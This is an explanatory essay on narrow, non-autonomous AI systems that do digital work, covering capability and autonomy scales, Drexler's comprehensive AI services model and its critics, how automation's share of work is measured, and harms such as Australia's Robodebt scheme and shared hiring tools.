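# Governing narrow AI systems that carry out digital work

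## What is a narrow AI system without autonomy?

A narrow AI system does one task or a small, fixed set of tasks. Recruiters use such systems to rank job applicants, landlords to set rents, and insurers to sort incoming claims. In each case people chose the task, and the system does not pick its own goals or plan its own work. The tasks are digital work, meaning that the inputs and outputs are both information on a computer.

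A system of this sort has a vendor, the organisation that makes it and supplies it to others, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it on its own staff, customers or citizens. A large deployer may run many narrow systems at once, from different vendors and in departments that have little to do with each other.

Discussion of AI risk often focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Narrow systems have a much smaller range of abilities, but they can still affect who gets an interview and what a tenant pays, so it helps to be exact about what they do and do not lack.

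### Breadth and skill

The term AGI tends to combine four properties: the breadth of tasks a system can do, its skill at a task, its autonomy, and its power to affect the world. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that requires autonomy, skill and breadth. Other definitions leave autonomy out. A system can score high on one of the four properties and low on the rest.

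*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades a system's breadth, which it calls generality, from G.0 to G.5. A system at G.0 cannot do any task in any domain. At G.1 it has mastered one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer that ability even to a closely related task. At G.2 it can do a family of similar tasks, such as board games or the tasks that make up driving. At G.3 it works across families that require different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. At G.4 it covers most human cognitive domains, and at G.5 it covers all of them.

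Narrow systems are rated G.1 or G.2 for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree, and the boundary above G.2 is not sharp. A tool that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and drafts a query to the supplier could reasonably be placed on either side of it.

A narrow AI system can have any level of skill. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposed "levels of AGI", compares a system with adults who already have the skill in question. "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The levels apply to both narrow and general systems. Among narrow systems, the spelling checker Grammarly is rated Expert and the chess computer Deep Blue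 Exceptional. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish are both rated Superhuman. Morris and colleagues made these ratings in September 2023, when they rated the best general chatbots as Emerging on most tasks.

Percentiles are a good measure of skill at chess, where games have winners, but a much less useful measure of skill at ranking job applicants. Experienced recruiters disagree about who the best candidate is, and an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A vendor who claims expert-level ranking should therefore be able to say which experts the system matched, and on what outcome.

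### Autonomy and automation

Morris and colleagues keep autonomy apart from both breadth and skill. Their separate scale, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, runs from no AI at all, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted theirs from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. In plain words, their levels are:

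- **A.0, no autonomy.** The system acts only when and how a person tells it to.
- **A.1, restricted.** The system does a single task automatically. People directly oversee everything else.
- **A.2, partial.** The system does a range of tasks automatically, and a person stays engaged and ready to take over at any time.
- **A.3, intermediate.** The system does most tasks by itself but relies on a person for the critical decisions.
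- **A.4, high.** The system does all tasks by itself in certain circumstances. A person oversees it when those circumstances do not hold.
- **A.5, full.** The system does all tasks with no oversight or control.

Most narrow systems without autonomy belong at A.0 or A.1. A weakness of the scale is that it partly counts tasks, so it measures some breadth as well as autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place a Waymo robotaxi at A.4 although it only drives, which suggests that "all tasks" means all the tasks within one job. On that reading, an insurance tool that settles small claims overnight unsupervised could also reach A.4. Whether it should be rated that high depends on the difference between automation and autonomy.

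A task is automated when a machine carries it out, whether or not the machine chooses anything. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a system as automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and as autonomous only if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. NASA's definitions, which appear in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), require less of an autonomous system. Automation follows a pre-planned set of instructions, and autonomy is the capacity to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) distinguishes the two because an autonomous system has to reach its goal in situations for which nobody could have written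 the rules in advance.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use the word "autonomy" differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, they define it as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without user involvement. They count an agent whose only tool is a calculator as highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background without supervision. They say it lacks agency, however, because having only one tool gives it very little capacity to act on an intention.

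The overnight claims tool is highly autonomous by that definition but only automated by the ISO/IEC one. Narrow systems are best described by a definition closer to ISO/IEC's, in which autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without direction from a person. Running unattended does not by itself make a system autonomous in this sense. The claims tool scores each claim and pays those below a threshold a manager set. It does not decide to investigate a claimant, or lower the threshold because the budget is running out.

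This usage can mislead, since "no autonomy" can sound like "little to worry about". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that systems at A.1 may need only simple governance, such as periodic review, because their actions are predictable and tightly constrained. That is sensible for a tool that handles ten files a day, but one that handles ten thousand a night could repeat the same mistake many times before the next review.

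### Carrying out a task and mediating it

Some narrow systems carry out a task from start to finish, such as transcribing a call, translating a contract or paying an invoice. Others mediate, meaning they stand between people and a decision or transaction and rank, filter, price or route it.

A recruiter may receive 600 applications and have time to read only 30. A tool ranks the applications, and the recruiter starts at the top. The tool rejects nobody, and a person makes every decision to interview, but the applicant ranked 400th has no chance because the recruiter won't read that far.

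In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the primary output of an AI system is a prediction, and recommendations, decisions and actions can follow from it. A deployer chooses how many of those steps to hand over to the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. They also contrast a medical system that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that administers treatment through connected devices. In each pair, both systems could make the same prediction.

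Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that AI systems can have significant power even if they only make recommendations. They grade a system's power to affect the world, which they call efficacy, by how much it can change in its environment and how consequential that environment is. They call an environment "mediated" if the system can influence the outside world only through human intermediaries.

| How much the system can change | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
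|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it only observes) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| A little | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| A substantial amount, with lasting effect | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Nearly everything | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system that acts only through people can thus reach E.4, the level Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo robotaxi, which drives through traffic. They give AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, only E.1 despite its skill, because its actions affect only the game.

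Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels as heuristics and accept that the weights may need to change from one use to another, so placing an influential adviser and a robotaxi at the same level is only a rough comparison. It still supports the point that a human intermediary does not by itself keep a system's effects small. The overnight claims tool does not fit neatly into the table, because it pays or withholds money without a human intermediary but does not act on anything physical. Much automated office work is like this, and anyone applying the scale to it has to use judgement.

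### Models and products

A model is the trained part of a system. It turns an input into a score, a label or a passage of text. A product is what the deployer buys and its staff use. It includes one or more models, along with screens, data connections, permissions and rules about what happens to each output. Feng and colleagues similarly describe AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more models.

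The four properties depend mostly on how a model is deployed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single model's profile can vary hugely with the tools developers attach to it and the environment they put it in. Web access, memory, a connection to a payment system or a launch to hundreds of millions of users can each move it up a level. They therefore recommend reappraising each deployment regularly.

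Feng and colleagues work through an example in which the model, tools and computer stay the same. A user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request. In a more autonomous version, the agent writes the plan, carries it out and consults the user along the way. These are sketches, not experiments, but they show that a developer can give a very capable model very little autonomy.

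Some companies already manage their systems on this basis. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a large enterprise sets out one scale for an AI agent's capability and another for the autonomy the company allows it. The capability rating informs how much autonomy the agent gets but does not determine it.

A product can also be narrower than the model it runs on. A general-purpose model can attempt a very wide range of tasks, but a vendor can put it behind an interface that only accepts a CV and returns a number. How securely the product stays narrow is a separate question.

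### Three systems on the four scales

A product's label is a poor guide to its category. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still has no standard definition, and that researchers may use it for a system that calls tools, one that pursues a multi-step objective or one that adapts over time. A buyer will learn more by asking which of these properties a product has.

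The table below grades three kinds of product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not grade the first two, so those grades are estimates based on their descriptions of the levels. The system they graded that is closest to the third is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, an older Anthropic model, which they placed at A.3, E.3 and G.3.

| | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | G.1 | Hard to establish, as there is no agreed right order | A.1 | E.2 at one employer, more if many employers use it |
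| Rent-pricing tool | G.1 | Testable against the landlord's revenue, less so against a fair price | A.1 | E.2 for one landlord, E.3 if it shapes a local market |
| General-purpose agent | G.3 or G.4 | Uneven, and different for each task | A.3, or lower if the user approves each step | About E.3 |

The rent-pricing tool uses data such as current rents and vacancies to propose a price for each flat. If a staff member must accept the price, the tool mediates. If the price goes straight to the listing, the landlord has added automation, but the tool still sets only the price. Its power depends on how many flats it prices. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe intermediate impact as noticeable and persistent change, which sometimes creates a new equilibrium that would not otherwise have arisen. A tool that prices a large share of a city's flats could plausibly have that kind of impact.

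OpenAI's "dots", always-on assistants inside ChatGPT, are an example of general-purpose agents. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes how a user can connect one dot to several computers and choose which it uses for each task. The dot can test an app on a second machine and send back screenshots while the user keeps working. A dot can do a much wider range of tasks than the rent tool and has much more autonomy, but the two may be equally powerful.

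The strongest models of late 2026 are general, and their makers increasingly sell them as agents that act for the user. One of these models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, led an independent index of model capability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Narrow systems without autonomy are therefore one part of what organisations deploy, and they are not at the technical frontier.

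### Many narrow systems together

All of these scales grade one system at a time. Suppose a firm's digital work consists of 400 distinct tasks, and the firm buys 300 narrow systems that each do a different one. Each system covers a quarter of one per cent of the tasks and is graded G.1. Together, they automate three quarters of the firm's digital tasks without any general system.

It is not obvious how to describe such a firm. A collection of narrow AI systems can cover most digital tasks although none of them is general, so assessing each system separately may reveal nothing remarkable, even in an organisation where machines do most of the work. Morris and colleagues list Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, as an example of something general that is not AI. The marketplace is general as a whole, though each job may be very small. Morris and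 colleagues do not extend this idea to a collection of narrow AI systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and leave the question open.

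## Can narrow systems together do most digital work?

It is not obvious whether a firm could keep adding narrow systems until machines did nearly all of its digital work. The best-known argument that it could is in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a large enough collection of AI systems, each doing a limited task, would amount to general intelligence even if no single system was general. He called this "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS).

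Much of the writing on advanced AI at the time assumed a single agent that could do anything a person can and pursued its own goals. Drexler accepted that people could build such an agent, and that advanced services would make it easier to build, but he denied that anyone would need one to do the work.

### From research to services

The argument begins with how people make AI. Researchers choose a problem, define the range of solutions to search, specify an objective, and run an optimisation method until they have a system that does the task. Drexler calls the resulting systems services. Rohin Shah's (2019) summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time.

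Translation is Drexler's main example. A translation system takes in text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. Translating well might require a lot of knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. Drexler thinks the system could have superhuman knowledge of all three and still do nothing except translate. A service with very broad knowledge can therefore be limited to a narrow task.

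The next step concerns AI research and development (R&D) itself:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI R&D that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate those parts too.

The conclusion follows, but the argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler adopts as a hypothesis. Someone who doubts that AI will ever cover every human task has no reason to accept the rest. He did have evidence for the early stages. By 2017 researchers were using automated search to tune the settings of neural networks and to find better network designs. People still had to define what the search would cover, and he expected that to remain true for some time.

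If machines can do AI R&D, building a new service is itself a service they can provide. This includes interpreting what a client wants, suggesting ways to build it, asking for clarification, testing the result, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. Requests that no existing system can handle go to the services that build new ones. Shah explains that the collection is "comprehensive" in the sense that it can do any task, because it can build whatever service is missing.

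Drexler separates developing a system from using it. A translation product does not need to contain the tools that built it. The product stays stable while its developers pool experience from every copy in use and then release a better version. The technology can improve quickly, even if machines do most of the development, and no system has to rewrite itself.

### Matching tasks to services

Drexler explains how a collection of services could be general by picturing all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a patch of the space, like a tile on a floor, and more general services cover larger patches. A gap is a task for which nobody has built a service yet. Specialised services can together cover a large part of the space if there are enough of them.

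He suggests that developers could also use this picture as a working mechanism. Neural networks commonly represent a sentence, an image or a product as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and similar items get similar vectors. A common measure of how similar two vectors *q* and *k* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, and close to 0 for most pairs of random vectors with many dimensions. Developers could train vectors for tasks and services together. Each service would have a stored vector *k*, each request would get a vector *q*, and a program would select the services whose vectors are most similar to *q*.

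Looking up services in this way seems feasible at a very large scale. Drexler cites a 2017 search method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. The retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products. It is harder to handle the many requests that need several services in the right order, because a service that closely resembles the request may be only one of those needed.

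If no existing narrow system can handle a request, the first option is metalearning, which uses methods that quickly train or adapt a system for a task that is new to it. The next is a full set of AI R&D services, which would be slower and cost more but would cover a wider range of tasks.

Drexler uses engineering design to show how services might share a complex job. One component talks to the client and turns the conversation into an informal description. Another converts that description into a technical specification, going back to the client when something is unclear. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A library stores earlier designs for later projects to reuse. Drexler observes that human engineers organise their work in much the same way. A single all-purpose system would have to perform these steps internally, where nobody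 could inspect them.

People still make the high-level choices in this scheme. The need for speed can favour handing decisions to machines in financial trading or missile defence, but strategy usually allows time to think. Drexler argues that a system that can make excellent decisions could also propose excellent options, so senior managers and officials would have little reason to give up their authority.

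### The comparison with organisations

Drexler also appeals to the division of labour. A large company can do what no individual can because it employs specialists. A chemical manufacturer, for example, needs people who understand organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Merging their daily work would bring little benefit, because each job mostly uses its own knowledge. Managing across the jobs is a separate task, and he thinks it requires only a little of the knowledge used in each one.

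One weakness of the comparison is that a company's specialists are people with general abilities. A chemist who receives an order for 4,000 litres of solvent instead of 400 will probably ring the purchasing team to check. A narrow ordering system will process the order unless someone has set a limit. Staff make many small corrections like this, few of which appear in a list of the firm's tasks.

His other example is a neural network for translation from 2017. One component sends fragments of each sentence to a few small "expert" networks, which it selects from a pool of thousands. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This is good evidence that specialisation helps, but weaker evidence for separate services, because the developers trained the experts together and didn't specify what each one was for.

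### Do long tasks come apart?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing his objections in *Comments on CAIS*. Ngo (2019) accepts much of the model and is broadly sympathetic to the claim that services will be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as people do. Ngo and Drexler are fairly close on how far services could spread, but they disagree about whether services can compete with a unified system on the hardest work.

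Ngo's main objection is that many complex tasks do not divide into separable parts. He gives writing his comments on Drexler's ideas as an example. For most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of those ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on wide background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He does not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay.

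Much long office work depends on keeping track of why earlier steps were taken. An analyst who spends three weeks on a report about whether to close a warehouse may learn something in the second week that makes the first week's figures misleading. Separate systems could collect the figures, draw the charts and write the text, but something also has to keep track of why the figures were collected and detect that the reason no longer applies.

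Drexler replied to this kind of objection in emails that Shah published in part. He thinks a unified agent looks simpler than it is because its mechanism is hidden, and that this leads many people to feel it would naturally be more integrated, flexible or efficient than a set of services. Whatever keeps a three-week report coherent must have a structure, and developers could in principle build that structure where people can see it.

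Ngo argues that people may be unable to specify the best parts of an intelligent system, or even to understand them. If "service" meant any component that performs some useful computation, each lobe of the human brain would count as one. But Drexler's model requires each service to do a known task, and Ngo expects that requirement to greatly reduce performance.

Some evidence supports this view. Shah points out that in computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task end to end did better than systems with a more structured design. He expects services to arrive first, because structured approaches need less computing power. Integrated systems would then gradually replace them as data, computing power and model capacity grow. However, the same result may not carry over to a three-week report, because the task is much longer than recognising an image and training examples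 that record every step are much harder to find.

There is also a middle option, in which products stay separate but share part of their learning. A commenter on Shah's summary described a language service that supports a text classifier, a keyboard auto-corrector and a translator, each of which sends its errors back to improve the service. Shah agreed that this was possible, but warned that the shared part would become harder for people to interpret.

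### The system that does the coordinating

Even if a job divides neatly, someone or something has to put the results together. Ngo argues that combining services to perform well on new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. A system trained to do this would also need superhuman planning ability, and perhaps very long training episodes, to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guesses that Drexler would build the coordinating system out of bounded services as well. The disagreement would then again be about how well divided services compete with a unified system.

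In the discussion of Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why someone could not connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. The services would already exist, so joining them would add little complexity. Shah replied that the combination would still differ from a single goal-directed agent, because nobody would have trained it as a whole towards one long-term goal and people could read the plan before the second service carried it out. Dai had already suggested that someone in a hurry might skip that check.

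Peter McCluskey, another participant, thought that Drexler would not want anyone to give software a goal as broad as curing cancer, and that people would first break it into narrower tasks. McCluskey also thought that organisations would probably restrict access to the most powerful planning services.

The exchange shows that "bounded" and "narrow" are different properties. A planning service is bounded if it has a fixed budget, stops after an hour and returns a single document, but it is hardly narrow if it can plan both a drug trial and a factory closure. Much of Drexler's argument requires only that services be bounded. The claim that narrow systems could do most digital work requires that the services doing it also be narrow.

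Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), raised a similar doubt about unfamiliar tasks. Planning a defence against a nuclear attack, for instance, has few precedents to learn from. People approach such problems with common sense, which they probably have because they know something about thousands of other subjects. Drexler agrees that these tasks may call for systems that have a fairly complete model of the world and can reason across subjects and learn on the spot, but he still calls such systems services. Alexander was unsure whether a system like that could avoid being an agent.

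Alexander also asked whether thinking well requires some agency. People decide which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to look at first. A research tool that cannot make these choices needs a person to make them. By 2019, AI systems had solved difficult problems without making such choices, and Alexander did not know whether that would continue.

### What language models changed

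Ngo raised another objection that later looked important. People use most of the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need similar abilities, Ngo argued, combining those services in one system would probably be more efficient, especially if the system could learn new tasks without retraining.

Large language models, general-purpose models that learn mainly from text, have borne out much of this. In 2023, Drexler said that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this weakened his case that a unified system would be more complex to build, though he did not think it decisive. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them.

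He still thought his abstract model fitted the new technology well. Developers adapt a general model to a particular role with extra training and instructions, and its general ability makes this easier. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people wanted and coordinate other models. These services would come to do the same work as general agents, though he thought people would find them easier to monitor and correct. This is quite close to Ngo's view that coordination needs a broad system.

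*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment published more than four years after the report, still agrees with many parts of it but finds that it neglected foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to many uses. The report had left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A commenter on the reassessment went further and argued that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

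Drexler's description and his critics' can both be right, because a narrow product can run on a general model. A software company might sell 50 narrow products, including a contract checker, a call summariser and an expenses auditor, that all run on the same general model. Drexler's description fits the products fairly well, and his critics' description fits the model. A firm that bought all 50 could use narrow products for much of its digital work, but it would still be relying on general AI.

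### What the remaining work costs

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and narrow services can do 90 hours of that work 20 times faster. The services take 4.5 hours and the person takes 10 hours to do the rest, so the whole job takes 14.5 hours and goes about 6.9 times faster. Even if the services took no time, the person would still need 10 hours, so the job can never go more than 10 times faster.

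The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original hours that the services take over, and *s* is how many times faster they work.

| Share of hours the services take over | Speed-up if services are 20 times faster | Speed-up if services take no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
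| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

In the 90% case, the person's 10 hours make up more than two thirds of the new total. Making the services twice as fast would raise the speed-up from 6.9 to only 8.2. Moving another five hours of the person's work to the services, at their existing speed, would raise it to 10.3. The firm therefore gains more from automating the awkward tasks still left to the person than from buying faster tools. This is one source of the economic pressure to turn tools into agents.

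The example assumes that dividing up the job creates no extra work. In practice a person may have to prepare files for each service and check what comes back. If this adds five hours, the job takes 19.5 hours and the speed-up falls to 5.1. Every handover needs some attention, and this alone could make many very narrow services perform worse than a smaller number of broader ones.

Turnaround time also differs from the amount of labour a firm needs. A person who spends 10 hours on each job can start the next one while the services work on the first. Over a year, that person could complete up to ten times as many jobs as before, although each job is finished only 6.9 times faster. If each job also needs five hours of preparation and checking, the person could complete up to just under seven times as many.

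### Where the generality sits

A set of narrow systems can do a varied job only if something chooses the steps, connects them and deals with surprises. The general ability this requires may come from the people who designed the process, the staff who run it, or a program.

A furniture exporter might use four narrow systems to translate customers' emails, set prices, draft contracts and book freight. Suppose a customer in Lisbon asks for delivery two weeks early. This requires air freight, which raises the cost and changes the price, and the new price has to go into the contract. Each system can do its own task without being built to track these dependencies, but the customer's order will go wrong if the steps happen out of sequence.

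If early delivery is a common request, the exporter's software team can write the sequence down once, and an ordinary program can then pass each system's result to the next. No general AI is involved, since the team did the general thinking when it designed the process. This works very well for requests the team foresaw.

Suppose instead that the customer wants half the order delivered early, to a different address, because of a flood. If the team did not foresee this, an employee can read the email, work out what has to change and use the four systems one at a time. The narrow systems may still do most of the work, measured in hours, but the employee supplies all the generality. The 10 hours left in the worked example probably include a lot of this kind of work.

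The exporter could also give the email to a general-purpose model that calls the other systems as tools. The arrangement as a whole would then no longer be narrow, even though each tool still would be, because the model would decide which tools to use and in what order.

Drexler's matching program is harder to classify. If each request needs only one service, the program looks narrow, because it only sorts requests by sending each to the nearest service, although the requests may be about anything. But if it has to split a request into parts, order them and revise the order when something fails, it is doing the planning that Ngo had in mind.

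A firm that buys 300 tools also lacks the ability to build a new service when a new task comes up, which is what makes Drexler's collection comprehensive. The firm has to ask a vendor, whose engineers may take months, and its staff do the task by hand in the meantime. Until machines can reliably fill such gaps by themselves, the tools' generality will depend partly on the vendors' engineers.

Measured in hours, narrow systems could plausibly do most of the digital work that is repetitive and easy to specify. The argument that they could do nearly all digital work assumes that planning and coordination can also be split up. Neither Drexler nor his critics tested this assumption experimentally. They argued from engineering practice, human organisations and the recent history of machine learning. Language models have since strengthened the critics' case on coordination.

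### What the available measures count

The share of digital work that narrow systems do depends on whether it is measured in tasks, hours or complete jobs. Suppose a firm has 300 narrow systems that do 300 of its 400 tasks, or 75% of the tasks. If the other 100 tasks take up 60% of the working hours, the systems cover only 40% of the hours. If nearly every job includes at least one of those 100 tasks, the systems could finish almost no complete jobs without help.

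Four well-known measures of AI and work each use a different unit. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents whole freelance projects and assesses whether a client would accept the results. GDPval, from OpenAI, takes tasks from a range of occupations and has experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies how people use its Claude models, distinguishing between delegating a task and working through it with the model. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses on whether they use AI.

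A model could do well on separate tasks and badly on whole projects. If a project has ten steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all ten correctly only about 60% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody catches them. Scores for separate tasks also leave out the work of deciding what the tasks should be. A measure based on whole projects therefore addresses Ngo's objection about work that takes a long time more directly.

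A high rate of delegation would suggest that people are stepping back from the work, but would not establish that the system doing it was narrow. People delegate when they hand over a translation and accept the result, which is one bounded task, and also when they ask an agent to research and write a market report, which may involve many.

The survey of firms has the widest reach, since it is not limited to one company's models or to a set of test tasks. However, it only counts adopters, so a firm with one CV-ranking tool and a firm with 300 narrow systems both answer yes. A firm may also answer no because it does not realise that its payroll or fraud-detection software contains AI.

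The other three measures mostly cover general-purpose models and the agents that companies build on them. A rent-pricing tool or an invoice matcher is not included in a test of freelance projects, and it appears in the records of Claude's use only if it runs on Claude. The share of digital work done by narrow systems is therefore poorly known. A useful estimate would need records from inside firms showing which system handled each task, how many hours a person would have taken, and how much time staff spent preparing, checking and correcting the work.

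## How do systems that are neither general nor autonomous cause harm?

A system that is neither general nor autonomous can cause serious harm, even if it does only a small part of an organisation's work. An Australian government program produced unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of people by spreading their yearly earnings evenly over the year. Many employers can reject the same applicant because they bought their systems from the same vendor. Landlords who should be competing on rent can end up following one company's advice.

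### One error, hundreds of thousands of debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. It was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how it came about.

Robodebt did not use machine learning. The government had hoped to analyse the data with AI, according to Colquhoun (2023), in *The Robodebt Scandal*, but the national science agency's data specialists warned that the data might not be good enough. The department used "business rules" instead, which are fixed instructions that people write in advance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the process, which in outline was:

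1. The department took a person's yearly earnings from tax office records.
2. It divided them evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight.
4. If the averaged figure was higher, it invited the person to explain the difference.
5. If the person did not show that the report was right, it demanded repayment.

The error is in the second step. Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help in the fortnights when they had no income. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits from January to June.

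| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings she reported while on benefits | None due | A$0 |
| Apparent under-reporting | None | A$1,000 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but she now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Under a simplified benefit that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the averaged income would reduce her entitlement by A$450 a fortnight, creating a debt of A$5,850. The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$6,435.

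Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to concede that the method was unlawful, was in much the same position. She had worked full-time for half the financial year and then stopped to study. Few benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income through the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, put the share in Austaxpolicy at under 3% for those on youth payments, about 5% for the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Averaging was therefore wrong for almost everyone with earnings, although the size of the error varied.

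### What automation changed

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Royal Commission's overview, which explains that a mismatch used to lead to a manual review. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff chose the files most likely to contain a large overpayment and reviewed about 20,000 a year. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week.

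The new scheme also moved the work of checking from officials to recipients. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately omitted the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. In early trials, only about 40% of people had made contact, and anyone who did not could end up with a debt calculated from averaged income.

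Responding did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the yearly total, which was correct, without any warning that the department would then average it. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process.

Officials could have made the same mistake by hand. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme that also relied on employers' figures when a recipient did not respond. The automated scheme did more harm because it was faster. Robodebt eventually raised debts against 433,000 people. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, that would have taken more than 21 years, even if every review had ended in a debt.

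Reversing individual decisions does not correct the faulty rule that produced them. Tribunal members set aside some debts because averaging could not prove that the person owed anything. The department handled those cases one at a time and kept averaging for everyone else. Few outsiders could see the pattern because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions.

Officials knew about the legal problem from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the four other people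 it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct. These findings make it hard to blame the software for how long Robodebt lasted. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The government had already agreed to refund the money and had paid about A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. Many will receive a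 fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, but those with evidence of greater losses can claim more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed.

More general or autonomous software would not have made the arithmetic any worse. A general-purpose model that read the whole file might even have noticed that a recipient had enrolled on a course in January. But AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) argues that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. A similar mistake could be harder to spot in a more complex system. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports the Royal Commission's warning that more sophisticated AI could do even more damage because of its speed and scale, and that its failures would be harder to trace.

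### When employers share a screening tool

Robodebt had a single deployer, but when several deployers use the same system, a person can face the same error from each of them. Researchers call this shared use algorithmic monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop.

Suppose a well-qualified candidate applies to ten employers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is 20%.

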